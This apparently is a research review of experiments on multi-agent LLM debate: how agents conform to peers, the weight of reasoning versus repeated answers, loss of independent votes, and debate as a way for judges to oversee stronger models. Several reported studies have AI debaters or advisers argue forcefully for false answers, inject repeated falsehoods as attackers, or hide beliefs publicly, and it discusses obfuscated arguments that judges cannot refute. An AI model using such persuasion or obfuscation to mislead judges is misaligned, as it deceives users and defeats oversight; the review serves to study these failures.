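| Answering again alone | 1,923 | 37.0% | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 960 | 18.5% | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Seeing peers' reasoning as well | 487 | 9.4% | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Some other pattern | 143 | 2.8% | – | – | – |
| Nothing | 1,687 | 32.4% | – | – | – |

In the reflection control, where agents received no information from peers, more than a third of the answers changed. When agents saw their peers' answers, 46.9% changed, but over half of those had also changed in the control. Attributing every change in a debate to the other agents would therefore greatly overstate their influence.

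Agents kept 3,277 answers in the reflection control. When they saw only which answers their peers had chosen, they changed 960 of these (29.3%) to a peer's answer. These changes were conformity in that the agents had no new reasons to consider. Some may still have been spontaneous, because an agent that kept its answer in one control run might have changed it in another.

The proportions also depend on the model. In the reflection control, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% when it could see its peers' answers, so seeing them can also make an unstable agent change its own answers less often.

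### What the peers' reasoning adds

Among the 487 changes that required reasoning, slightly more were harmful flips than corrections. This group excludes many of the agents that were easiest to correct, because they had already changed on seeing the answers alone. Accuracy across all 5,200 cases still rose, from 42.2% after reflection to 44.5% after agents saw their peers' answers and 45.9% after they saw the reasoning too.

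The full debate did not improve the group's accuracy over reflection. On the full set of 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time after each. Debate corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on 107 others. An agent that joins an already correct majority improves its own score but not the group's.

Peers can also correct an agent only if at least one of them has the right answer. Among agents that were wrong and kept their answer in the reflection control, 49% had no peer with the right answer. Hao and colleagues therefore compared wrong agents that had at least one correct peer with agents that were right, after adjusting for how many peers shared each agent's first answer. When agents saw only their peers' answers, 33.1% of the wrong agents switched to the right answer and 24.4% of the right ones switched to a wrong answer. When they also saw their peers'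 reasoning, the rates rose to 40.4% and 32.1%.

The right answer therefore had an advantage even without an argument, perhaps because an agent can recognize it once a peer suggests it. Reading peers' reasoning made agents more likely to switch both to and from the right answer, and left the advantage about the same size. The most vulnerable were the 98 agents that had the right answer but no peer who agreed. Of these, 68% gave it up after seeing their peers' answers, and 96% did after reading their peers' reasoning.

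Another experiment varied what a single peer wrote in support of a wrong answer. The table shows how often the agent adopted it.

| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and general text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and a plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

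All three models adopted the wrong answer most often when the peer gave an argument about the question itself. They were responding to the argument's content, but a specific and plausible argument can still be false. Text that only resembled reasoning also swayed GPT-4o, but it made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to agree. The rates are much higher than an ordinary debate would produce, because Hao and colleagues chose cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. The plausible arguments were also longer than the other messages, which may account for part of their effect.

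### Answers that change before the agent writes

If an agent reconsiders a question by writing out its reasoning, it should reach its new answer while writing. Batra and colleagues tested this on three small models with questions about knowledge, moral values and safety. They interrupted the agent after it had read its peers' messages but before it had written anything, and checked which answer option had the highest probability. They compared that option with the answer the agent gave after writing out its full reasoning. The table covers only responses in which the agent changed its previous answer.

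| Model | New answer already in place, debate | New answer already in place, reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In roughly half to two thirds of the changes during debate, the new answer was already the most probable one before the agent wrote anything. Its written reasoning can't have produced that answer, though it may have confirmed it. In the reflection control, most new answers became the most probable only while the agent was writing.

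When Batra and colleagues inserted reasoning about an unrelated question before forcing Qwen to answer, the difference between debate and reflection shrank from 43 points to 5. The debate figure fell only to 52.6%, while the reflection figure rose to 48.0%. Neutral filler of the same length had little effect. The unrelated reasoning seems to have brought forward changes that agents would otherwise have made later, so the timing of a change doesn't reflect peer influence alone.

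An agent that decides early may still have used its peers' reasons, because the model processes the whole prompt, including those reasons, before it produces its first word. In the invented debate about a price that rises and falls by 20%, agent A could read C's calculation and immediately favor "4% lower" without repeating the multiplication.

To find out which part of a message has the most influence, Batra and colleagues removed either the peer's final answer or its reasoning. They measured the effect on

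*m* = ln(probability of the peer's answer / probability of the agent's previous answer)

For Qwen, the answer alone raised *m* by 0.59, the reasoning alone by 1.31 and the complete message by 1.95. Because *m* is a logarithm, these increases multiply the odds of the peer's answer by 1.8, 3.7 and 7.0. Suppose an agent assigns its own answer four times the probability of the peer's, so that the odds of the peer's answer are 0.25. The answer alone raises the odds to 0.45 and the reasoning alone to 0.93. Only the complete message raises them above 1, to 1.76, so only then does the agent switch to the peer's answer.

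A peer's reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined effect of its reasoning and final answer in Qwen, and 60% in Gemma. These shares may be somewhat too high, because reasoning often reveals the answer even without the final line, as when a calculation ends at £96. Still, the experiment is good evidence that agents use their peers' reasoning and don't just count their answers.

### The apparent source of a message

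An agent that can see its previous answer favors it partly because the prompt labels it as the agent's own. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two responses, so that a peer's response appeared as the agent's own previous opinion. This multiplied the odds that the agent would choose the peer's answer by 2.1 in Qwen, 3.0 in Llama and 3.7 in Gemma. Moving the response to another place in the prompt had almost no effect.

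They also described the peer as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table shows how much each change in the description multiplied the odds that the agent gave the peer's answer.

| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor to strong track record | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
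| Member of the public to professor | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

In all three models, a peer described as a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. The descriptions were invented, though, and an agent in a real debate rarely has a reliable record to consult.

Status can matter more in other settings. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) reports that models were generally more likely to give in to a user who claimed expertise, though this varied by model.

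Some apparent deference may not depend on a source. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, had six small open models answer a question, read six lines that all gave the same wrong answer, and answer again. The lines had no speaker or were attributed to numbered people or a panel of experts. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

| What the model read before answering again | Correct answers abandoned |
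|---|---|
| A request to check its answer | 10.3% |
| Six lines with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Six lines from numbered people | 57.4% |
| Six lines from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Most of the effect remained when the six lines had no speaker, and attributing them to the expert panel added only 13 points. When the lines gave the right answer instead, the models corrected 63.1% of their mistakes. They seem to have treated repeated text as evidence whether or not it was attributed to anyone. Hu and Qu also found that repeating a line could be as persuasive as attributing it to more speakers, so the models weren't reliably counting independent opinions.

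The models had no chance to reason before they answered, and six bare assertions are a crude substitute for a debate. Even so, the result makes "conformity" a less certain explanation for why Hao and colleagues' agents adopted an answer after seeing only their peers' choices. The agents may have been responding more to the repeated answer than to the group.

### More agreement, fewer independent opinions

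In Batra and colleagues' experiment, a vote after three rounds of debate was slightly more accurate than a vote on the agents' first answers. But the rate at which every agent agreed on the same wrong answer rose by more than accuracy did. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

| Difference | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, debate minus first vote | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
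| Wrong unanimity, debate minus reflection | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |

Llama's gain in accuracy could be chance. With Llama, all three agents agreed on a wrong answer for 11.8% of questions after reflection and 19.2% after debate. Accuracy doesn't measure this change, because a two-to-one vote for a wrong answer counts the same as a unanimous one. But a user has more reason to trust an answer when all three agents agree on it.

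Debate mostly strengthened the existing majority. When a group that began split two to one became unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. When the first majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups became unanimous on that wrong answer in 76% of cases, compared with 54% and 43% after reflection.

Batra and colleagues express this loss of independence as a number of effective independent voters. They score each agent as right or wrong on every question and calculate *r*, the correlation between the agents' scores. For three agents,

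effective independent voters = 3 / (1 + 2*r*)

The average of *k* independent scores has 1/*k* of the variance of a single score, while the average of three scores with pairwise correlation *r* has (1 + 2*r*)/3 of it. Setting the two equal gives the formula, *k* = 3/(1 + 2*r*). If the agents' errors are independent, *r* is 0 and three agents count as three voters. If *r* is 0.5, they count as 1.5. If *r* is 0.95, they count as about 1.03, so the second and third agents add almost nothing.

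After twelve rounds on questions where the agents had initially disagreed, the debating groups had 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, while groups that had only reflected had 1.70 to 2.10. These figures imply correlations between agents' errors of 0.90 to 0.97 for debate and 0.21 to 0.38 for reflection. In the debating groups, the advantage that a majority gets from independent errors had nearly disappeared, so a final vote was about as accurate as any single agent.

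A low number of effective voters means that the agents' agreement provides little extra evidence. Three matching answers before a discussion are much better evidence than three matching answers after it. A low number does not prove that the debate did harm, because agents that always recognized the right answer when one of them had it would also be right and wrong together.

### Agents that give in but keep the premise

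An agent may state the majority's answer while its internal activity still reflects the reasoning behind its original answer. Ni and Zou (2026) looked for this in *Silent Dissent* using questions that need an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia, a model has to work out that the country is Spain. Three scripted peers then all give a wrong answer, such as Rome, without naming any country.

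The researchers used a Jacobian lens, which uses activity in a model's middle layers to estimate which words the model is inclined to produce. Their score is how often the original intermediate step ("Spain") ranked among the top 100 tokens, minus how often an unrelated alternative did. A score of zero means the lens detected no trace of the original step. The table compares two conditions, one in which agents could see their own earlier answer and one in which the researchers hid it. For each, it shows how often agents gave in and the score for those that did.

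| Model | Gave in, answer visible | Gave in, answer hidden | Score, answer visible | Score, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Agents from three of the four models still represented the original step while stating their peers' answer, even though they could see their own earlier answer. Agents from all four models did so when that earlier answer was hidden, so they must have worked the step out again from the question.

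A model can represent a premise without treating it as true. For example, the words "Sagrada Familia" may activate a representation of Spain even when the model is about to answer "Rome". Ni and Zou therefore tried strengthening the original step inside agents that had switched to their peers' answer. At the most effective setting, this restored the original answer in 41% of tests with Qwen3.5-4B and 19% with Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated step. It had no effect on Gemma or Llama. The Qwen agents seem to have adopted their peers' answer without losing the ability to reach their own, but the evidence for the other models is weaker.

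The agents' hidden premises were no better than their stated answers at identifying the correct answer. In the first round of unscripted debates, a vote on answers read from the agents' internal activity was right 69% to 79% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 71% to 81% for a vote on their stated answers.

### Agents that change without saying so

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, found the opposite mismatch. In their experiment, ten agents discuss a factual question for sixteen rounds, and some are attackers that keep asserting the same false answer. After each round, each ordinary agent also answers the question in a separate prompt, and the other agents don't see this answer.

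With no attacker, 0.6% of ordinary agents ended on the false answer. One attacker raised this to 44.8%, and three to 60.5%. With three attackers, ordinary agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. In most of the other turns, they avoided the claim or hedged. Agents that still had the right answer also often kept quiet, rejecting the false claim in only 61.9% of their turns.

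The two experiments differ in what counts as private. Ni and Zou examined a model's internal activity, while Huang and colleagues asked for another answer from an agent that could still see the last five rounds of discussion, including the false claim. The public settings differ too. Ni and Zou's agents had to state an answer, so they could not stay neutral, whereas an agent in an open conversation can ask a question or change the subject.

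The single attacker's effect is also strong evidence that one agent can override others. The attacker did far more damage than the lone opponents in Ko and colleagues' experiment, whose arguments the deciding agent read only once. Repetition may explain the difference, especially given how models respond to repeated lines that aren't attributed to any speaker. Additional peers gave little protection. Agents alone with an attacker ended on the false answer in 45.6% of cases, compared with 39.3% for agents in the larger group on the same questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

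### Hostile words, unchanged positions

Qian studied opinion questions, which have no correct answer. Pairs and trios of models discussed 50 survey questions about politics and society. On each turn, an agent had to be friendly and seek common ground, had to be hostile and test the other position, or had no instruction about tone. With each reply, it also reported how much it agreed with its peer and which survey option it now chose.

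Tone strongly affected stated agreement. Agents reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of friendly replies, depending on the models and the size of the group, and in 9.5% to 19.3% of hostile ones. A separate model that read the replies mostly confirmed these reports, so the agents weren't just choosing different labels. But in the two-agent debates, agents switched options in only 4.1% to 5.2% of turns, and 92.2% to 96.6% of their final choices matched their initial ones.

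In one exchange, two agents completely disagreed with the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. The hostile instruction led one to attack two of the other's reasons, including the claim that university is a fundamental right. The other accepted the criticism and rewrote its explanation, but neither had reason to change its answer. In many of these debates, the agents chose the same answer and argued about the reasons for it.

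Agents that switched answers usually conceded openly. When agents reported strong agreement after a peer disagreed with them, they switched options every time in groups of models from one developer and 55% of the time in mixed groups. Each of these figures comes from 20 turns or fewer. Agents that continued to disagree switched in at most 3.1% of cases.

Qian also secretly instructed one agent to oppose whatever its peer had just argued. Strong agreement in the peer's next reply fell from 50.0% to 6.3%, but the peer switched options only slightly more often, in 7.7% of cases compared with 6.4% in the original debates. A designer can easily make agents sound more critical of one another without making them reconsider.

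### Overturning a wrong majority

Factual debates can produce much larger changes. The puzzles in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* involve knights, who always tell the truth; knaves, who always lie; and a spy, who may do either. Three agents discuss one character at a time and try to work out everyone's role. The share of fully correct group solutions rose from 17.3% before the debate to 69.3% after it in puzzles with four characters, and from 3.3% to 36.0% in puzzles with eight.

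These gains are among the largest in research on peer debate, but the study had no reflection control. The procedure made agents examine every character separately, which might have helped them even without peers. A stronger model also settled ties.

Agents that began the discussion of a character in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Those that began in a wrong majority usually did not escape it. Gemini 2.5 Flash escaped in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite escaped in 3.6% in one of its teams.

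These reversals were rare, but of all the kinds of change, they had the strongest positive association with a team's final accuracy, and the association was stronger on harder puzzles. This is partly because a vote decides the result, so an agent that leaves a wrong majority of two can reverse the outcome.

Good arguments seem to have helped. A separate model rated the soundness of the agents' arguments, and agents that followed sound ones reached the right answer over 90% of the time. For agents that did not, the rate was usually below 55%. This doesn't prove that soundness persuaded them, because it is easier to make a sound argument for the right answer. But the result fits the idea that a debate corrects a wrong majority only if the majority can follow the argument against it.

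### Why some agents hold out and others give in

Whether a question is factual or a matter of opinion can't alone explain how readily agents change their answers. Agents barely moved on Qian's opinion questions, while those in several factual experiments gave in easily, perhaps because a factual question has an answer to converge on. But Batra and colleagues found some of the largest increases in unanimity on moral dilemmas and public policy questions, where debating Qwen3.5-9B agents ended up unanimous 37 and 34 percentage points more often, respectively, than agents that only reflected.

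Whether an agent changes its answer depends partly on whether the agents disagree at the start. Qian's agents agreed with each other most of the time, even without an instruction to be friendly, and an agent whose peer prefers the same option is offered no alternative. Hao and colleagues studied only questions on which the agents had given different answers, so at least one alternative was always available.

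Seeing its own earlier answer also tends to make an agent keep it. Qian measured the probability of an agent's chosen option before and after the agent stated its choice. It rose from 45.9% to 93.0% in Qwen3.8-27B and from 77.7% to 98.7% in Inkling, another open model. Ni and Zou's results suggest a similar effect, since every model except Llama gave in more often when it couldn't see its earlier answer.

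Task difficulty is another likely cause. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) compares models with the people in Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, who judged the lengths of lines after hearing a group of actors all give the same wrong answer. People went along with the group 32% of the time. Six models that could solve at least 70% of their tasks alone conformed 10.4% of the time, but each of the twelve models in the study tended to conform most on the tasks it found hardest. An agent that can't solve a problem has good reason to consult its peers, but it is less able to notice when they are wrong.

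## Whether the true side wins before a judge

The judge in a debate only has to recognize which of two debaters has the better case, not solve the problem. This works only if Irving and colleagues are right that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If they are wrong, the better debater wins, whether or not that debater's answer is true.

### What would support the premise

The most direct evidence that truth helps a debater win would be a debater that wins more often when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one, against the same opponents and judge. This advantage should also last as debaters become more skilled, since debate is meant for supervising very capable systems.

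Even if the true side wins most debates, that may not support the premise, because the judge may have known the answers already. If a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions alone and on 75 after hearing debates, the true side has won three quarters of the debates, but the debates have made the judge less accurate. A more informative measure compares how often debate corrects a judge who was wrong with how often it misleads one who was right.

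Equal win rates for true and false answers would count against the premise, and so would false arguments that nobody can refute in time. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Barnes and Christiano called this second problem "obfuscated arguments" in 2020. The dishonest debater builds a long, complicated chain of argument, and the honest one has no short, simple reply.

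A debater may also win with the true answer partly because it believes that answer. On subjective questions, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* found that models were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed, even though their arguments against their beliefs scored higher for quality. Capable models usually believe the right answer, so this effect could make truth seem more persuasive than it is. If so, a model that believed a wrong answer would have the same advantage when defending it.

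### Debates about a text the judge can't see

In the first experiments, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates about a story did not help people answer questions about it. A year later, Michael and colleagues used questions from the same collection and found that debate did help, and that it beat consultancy. They attributed the difference partly to longer debates, which continued until the judge chose to end them, and partly to a larger gap between what the debaters and the judge knew.

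Khan and colleagues then replaced the human debaters with language models. The table shows how often judges who could not read the story chose the right answer.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also tested what happens as debaters become more persuasive. To make a debater more persuasive, they had it write up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model, which had not read the story, picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. They entered 20 debaters of varying strength in a tournament and rated them with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. Debaters had higher ratings when they argued for the right answer, and the gap was wider for the more persuasive ones. In consultancy, however, judges became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive.

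This is the best evidence for the premise, but the setting favored the honest debater. Software checked every quotation, so debaters could choose what to quote but could not make quotations up. If the question is why a captain abandoned the ship, for example, the honest debater can quote the captain's explanation, while the opponent has to use a vaguer passage. The dishonest debater in Irving and colleagues' image experiment had the same disadvantage.

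The judges also started near chance, so they had few correct beliefs to lose. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than testing arguments.

Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern across more tasks. Judges who could not see the text reached more accurate verdicts when the debaters were more persuasive. Debaters differed less in persuasiveness when the judge had all the material, and the judge's accuracy also varied less. The overall effect of stronger debaters was small, and they call it only weakly encouraging. On the tasks without hidden text, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone.

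### Forceful falsehoods and calm truths

Style may sway a judge that has no quotations to check. Agarwal and Khanna (2025) tested this in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose wrong answers often reflect common misconceptions. One agent explained the right answer neutrally. The other defended a wrong answer forcefully and emotionally, under instructions not to express doubt. Each wrote once, with no chance to reply, and a judge built on the same model chose between them. Asked whether sharks can get cancer, for example, the second agent might answer "Absolutely not" and credit a unique immune system.

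The experiment used five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and ten length limits, from 30 to 300 words. To give more weight to confident mistakes, Agarwal and Khanna calculated

weighted override rate = total confidence in wrong verdicts / total confidence in all verdicts

The judge's confidence was its own rating out of 5, taken as a fraction, multiplied by the probability it assigned to its choice. A rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. Suppose a judge gets three of ten verdicts wrong, with a confidence of 0.9 in each wrong verdict and 0.5 in each right one. Its plain error rate is 30%, but its confidence-weighted error rate is 2.7/6.2, or 44%.

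Judges chose the forceful falsehood often and confidently enough to show that they can't be relied on to see through it. For most models, the rate at which the falsehood won, weighted by the judge's confidence, was lowest when answers were limited to 90 to 120 words. Shorter answers may have left out details the judge needed, while longer ones gave the false side more room for rhetoric. Most models also did worse on ordinary questions than on those written to trick them.

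Only the false side was allowed to persuade, so the experiment doesn't show that false answers are easier to defend. A fair test would let both sides argue as hard as they could, or sometimes assign the forceful style to the true answer. It would also record which answer the judge preferred before reading either argument.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with an adviser. The adviser received the same instruction to persuade them regardless of whether its answer was true or false. It had no opponent, so the study tests one-sided persuasion. The table shows how often participants adopted the adviser's answer in final conversations where the adviser disagreed with them.

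| Adviser | Participants' average confidence beforehand | Adviser's answer true | Adviser's answer false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 21% | 76% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 78% | 63% |
| Another person | 90% | 65% | 33% |

Arguing for the true answer was more persuasive than arguing for a false one only when participants were confident, and even then GPT-5's 15-point difference narrowly missed statistical significance. GPT-5 still talked 63% of participants out of a right answer they had been confident about. The human advisers were no more persuasive when they argued for the answer they had originally chosen (50%, compared with 48%), so sincerity doesn't explain their success with true answers.

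In another of these experiments, some participants read only a message stating which answer was correct. They accepted true messages 25% of the time and false ones 32% of the time. In full conversations, the rates were 81% and 48%. True answers seem to have an advantage only when they come with an argument and the listener knows enough to test it. The judge in a debate about an unfamiliar subject often lacks this knowledge, so the opposing debater has to supply it.

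### A critic that knows more than the judge

An opponent can supply such knowledge only if it has some. Elasky and colleagues studied this with programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles in which a model must infer the rule that transforms one grid into another. The judge saw the problem and the proposed answer, and in a debate it also saw the critic's opinion of that answer.

They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of one score for recognizing right answers and another for recognizing wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. If 70% of the answers are right, a judge that always approves is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 41%. The table shows how much debate improved the score over consultancy, and how often judges that reached a correct verdict had checked the claims themselves.

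| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
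| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic told right answers from wrong ones better than a judge that saw only the answer, but in the last two it did not. In the invented example about a price that rises and then falls by 20%, a critic that makes the same mistake of cancelling the percentages would approve the answer "unchanged" and give the judge no useful information.

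The judges in the last two pairs also checked less once a critic was present. They tended to summarize its opinion as testimony, while the other judges treated it as a claim to test. Both problems occurred in the same pairs, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The first gain also depended partly on the wording of the judge's prompt, and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler one.

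Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers, which judges in the successful pairs approved 7 to 10 points less often than in consultancy. But removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A judge that read only the critic's first message gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. These results therefore support getting a second opinion from a better-informed critic more than they support the idea that back-and-forth argument exposes lies. The critic also did not have to oppose a right answer, so the judge never had to resist a debater assigned to lie.

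### People judging debates about unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) assigned one debater the false side and gave neither debater a hidden text to quote. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological subjects, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research into such flights but concluded they were not viable.

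Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements for three rounds, writing at most 100 words each time. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The researchers collected 507 judgments from people and more than 75,000 from language models. The table shows the results for people who judged the same pair of statements again after reading a debate or questioning a single consultant.

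| Condition | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

Debate corrected 35% of people's wrong answers and overturned 11% of their right ones. The debate group happened to start below chance, so guessing again would also have moved its accuracy toward 50%, but it would have changed right and wrong answers at similar rates. In consultancy, right and wrong answers changed at nearly equal rates, as one would expect if people followed a consultant who was wrong half the time. Consultancy also raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate.

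The true side had a modest advantage with human judges, winning 57.6% of the time. The final scores for debate and consultancy differ by 9 points, which could be due to chance in groups of 92 and 80 people. People who started with a false belief about the general subject improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, which is still worse than random guessing.

The rules may also have made the false side easier to beat. Each debater had to keep to a general position on its subject, so the one defending the false statement about American policy had to argue that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and its opponent could cite Concorde. A debater who accepted the well-known facts and lied only about a detail would be harder to expose.

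Carro and colleagues also tested whether what people learned from the debate carried over to a different pair of statements about the same subject. In the new pair, 58.4% chose the right statement, which was not significantly better than chance.

### Model judges reading the same debates

The language models usually knew more about these subjects than the people did, so they had less to gain. The table shows how often the models were right when the researchers had given them no belief.

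| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. The order of the arguments explains most of Gemma's decline. Gemma was right in 67.7% of debates when the true side appeared first and in 27.3% when it appeared second, so it chose the first side about 70% of the time whether that side was true or false. Llama was right in 83.3% and 42.4% of debates, respectively. It also chose the first side more often than the second, but it chose either side more often when that side was true.

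Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. This fits the human results, though GPT-5.2 improved from a high starting point. They also suspect that debate helps less when the judge is too close to the debaters in ability, like Claude Sonnet 4, or too weak to follow them, like the small open models. This remains a guess because they did not vary the ability gap directly.

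Model judges sometimes do about as well as people, or better. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 correctly 70.1% of the time after a debate, and GPT-4o did so 69.8% of the time. Models given human-like personas reached 78.5% when the debaters knew those personas.

### Planting a false belief

To study judges that start out wrong, Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold a true belief about the general subject and others to hold a false one. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3% of the time on its own, but only 13.1% of the time when instructed to hold a false belief.

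Debate then moved Claude slightly further toward whatever it had been told to believe. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. GPT-5.2 moved further in the same directions, rising from 86.4% to 99.5% with a true belief and falling from 16.7% to 5.6% with a false one. By contrast, debate partly corrected Gemini 2.5 Pro when it had a false belief, raising its accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%.

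It is unclear how much of this reflects belief. The prompt told judges to answer authentically from their assigned perspective, but to revise that perspective if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that keeps the false answer may be unconvinced, or it may be playing its assigned role.

### Panels of judges

A panel could protect against one judge's errors. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three or seven model judges, with a majority of two to one or four to three holding the same planted belief. Each judge read the debate alone, then discussed it with the others for three rounds. Uniform panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Diverse panels drew on five models, and each judge had a different demographic persona. The table shows how often a judge in the minority changed its answer during the discussion.

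| Panel | Correct minority gave up the right answer | Wrong minority adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges, uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven judges, uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, diverse | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, diverse | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Correct minorities gave way more often than wrong ones in uniform panels, but less often in diverse panels. Discussion raised the accuracy of judges in diverse seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, but accuracy in uniform ones fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%.

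Requiring judges to agree lowered accuracy. Uniform three-judge panels that had to reach a consensus were right 44.0% of the time, compared with 53.8% for a simple vote and 55.3% for a vote weighted by confidence. Carro and colleagues counted the roughly 4% of panels that failed to agree as wrong, but even if all of those had been right, the consensus panels would have reached only about 48%. The pressure to agree mainly affected judges in the minority, who changed their answers 53.8% of the time when the panel needed a consensus and 25.1% when it did not.

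Voting also worked well for human judges. When the researchers sorted them into groups of three after the fact, the groups' majority answers were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, rising to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence.

### Does falsehood persuade better?

Carro and colleagues write that the results from the uniform panels could challenge Irving and colleagues' premise, because the wrong view prevailed more often even though the correct minority was more confident. Their other explanation is that judges with a planted false belief may have held on to it more firmly.

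The switching rates depend on both how persuasive the majority is and how stubborn the minority is, so they can't separate the two. Suppose true and false arguments are equally good and would each move 26% of judges who were open to them. If a third of the judges with a false belief ignore all arguments because their instructions tell them to keep their perspective, only about 17% of all judges with a false belief will switch. That is close to the observed 17.7%, even though false arguments are no more persuasive in this example.

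The confidence scores seem to count against this explanation. Judges in the correct minority reported an average confidence of 81.5, compared with 78.7 for those in the wrong minority. But the scores followed the planted belief more closely than they followed accuracy, so they may partly measure how well the answer fitted the judge's role, and may not measure how open the judge was to changing its mind.

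Diverse panels may have reversed the pattern for the same reason. False beliefs took hold least in those panels, so their wrong minorities may have been easier to correct from the start. The panels mixed models and personas, so the experiment doesn't show which of these made the difference.

There may be little pattern to explain, because the difference between correct and wrong minorities in the uniform three-judge panels was not statistically significant. Across all judges, not just those in the minority, discussion lowered accuracy by 12.4 points for those with a true belief and raised it by 11.4 points for those with a false one. Both groups moved toward their panel's majority by about the same amount, which conformity could explain without any difference in the quality of arguments.

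A better test would use judges that disagree without being told to, and would first measure how readily each one gives up its answer. The human panels come closer to this because people brought their own beliefs. After reading a debate, 127 people discussed it in small groups. Seven of the 80 who started with the right answer gave it up, and six of the 47 who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one.

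## What competition and training do to the debaters

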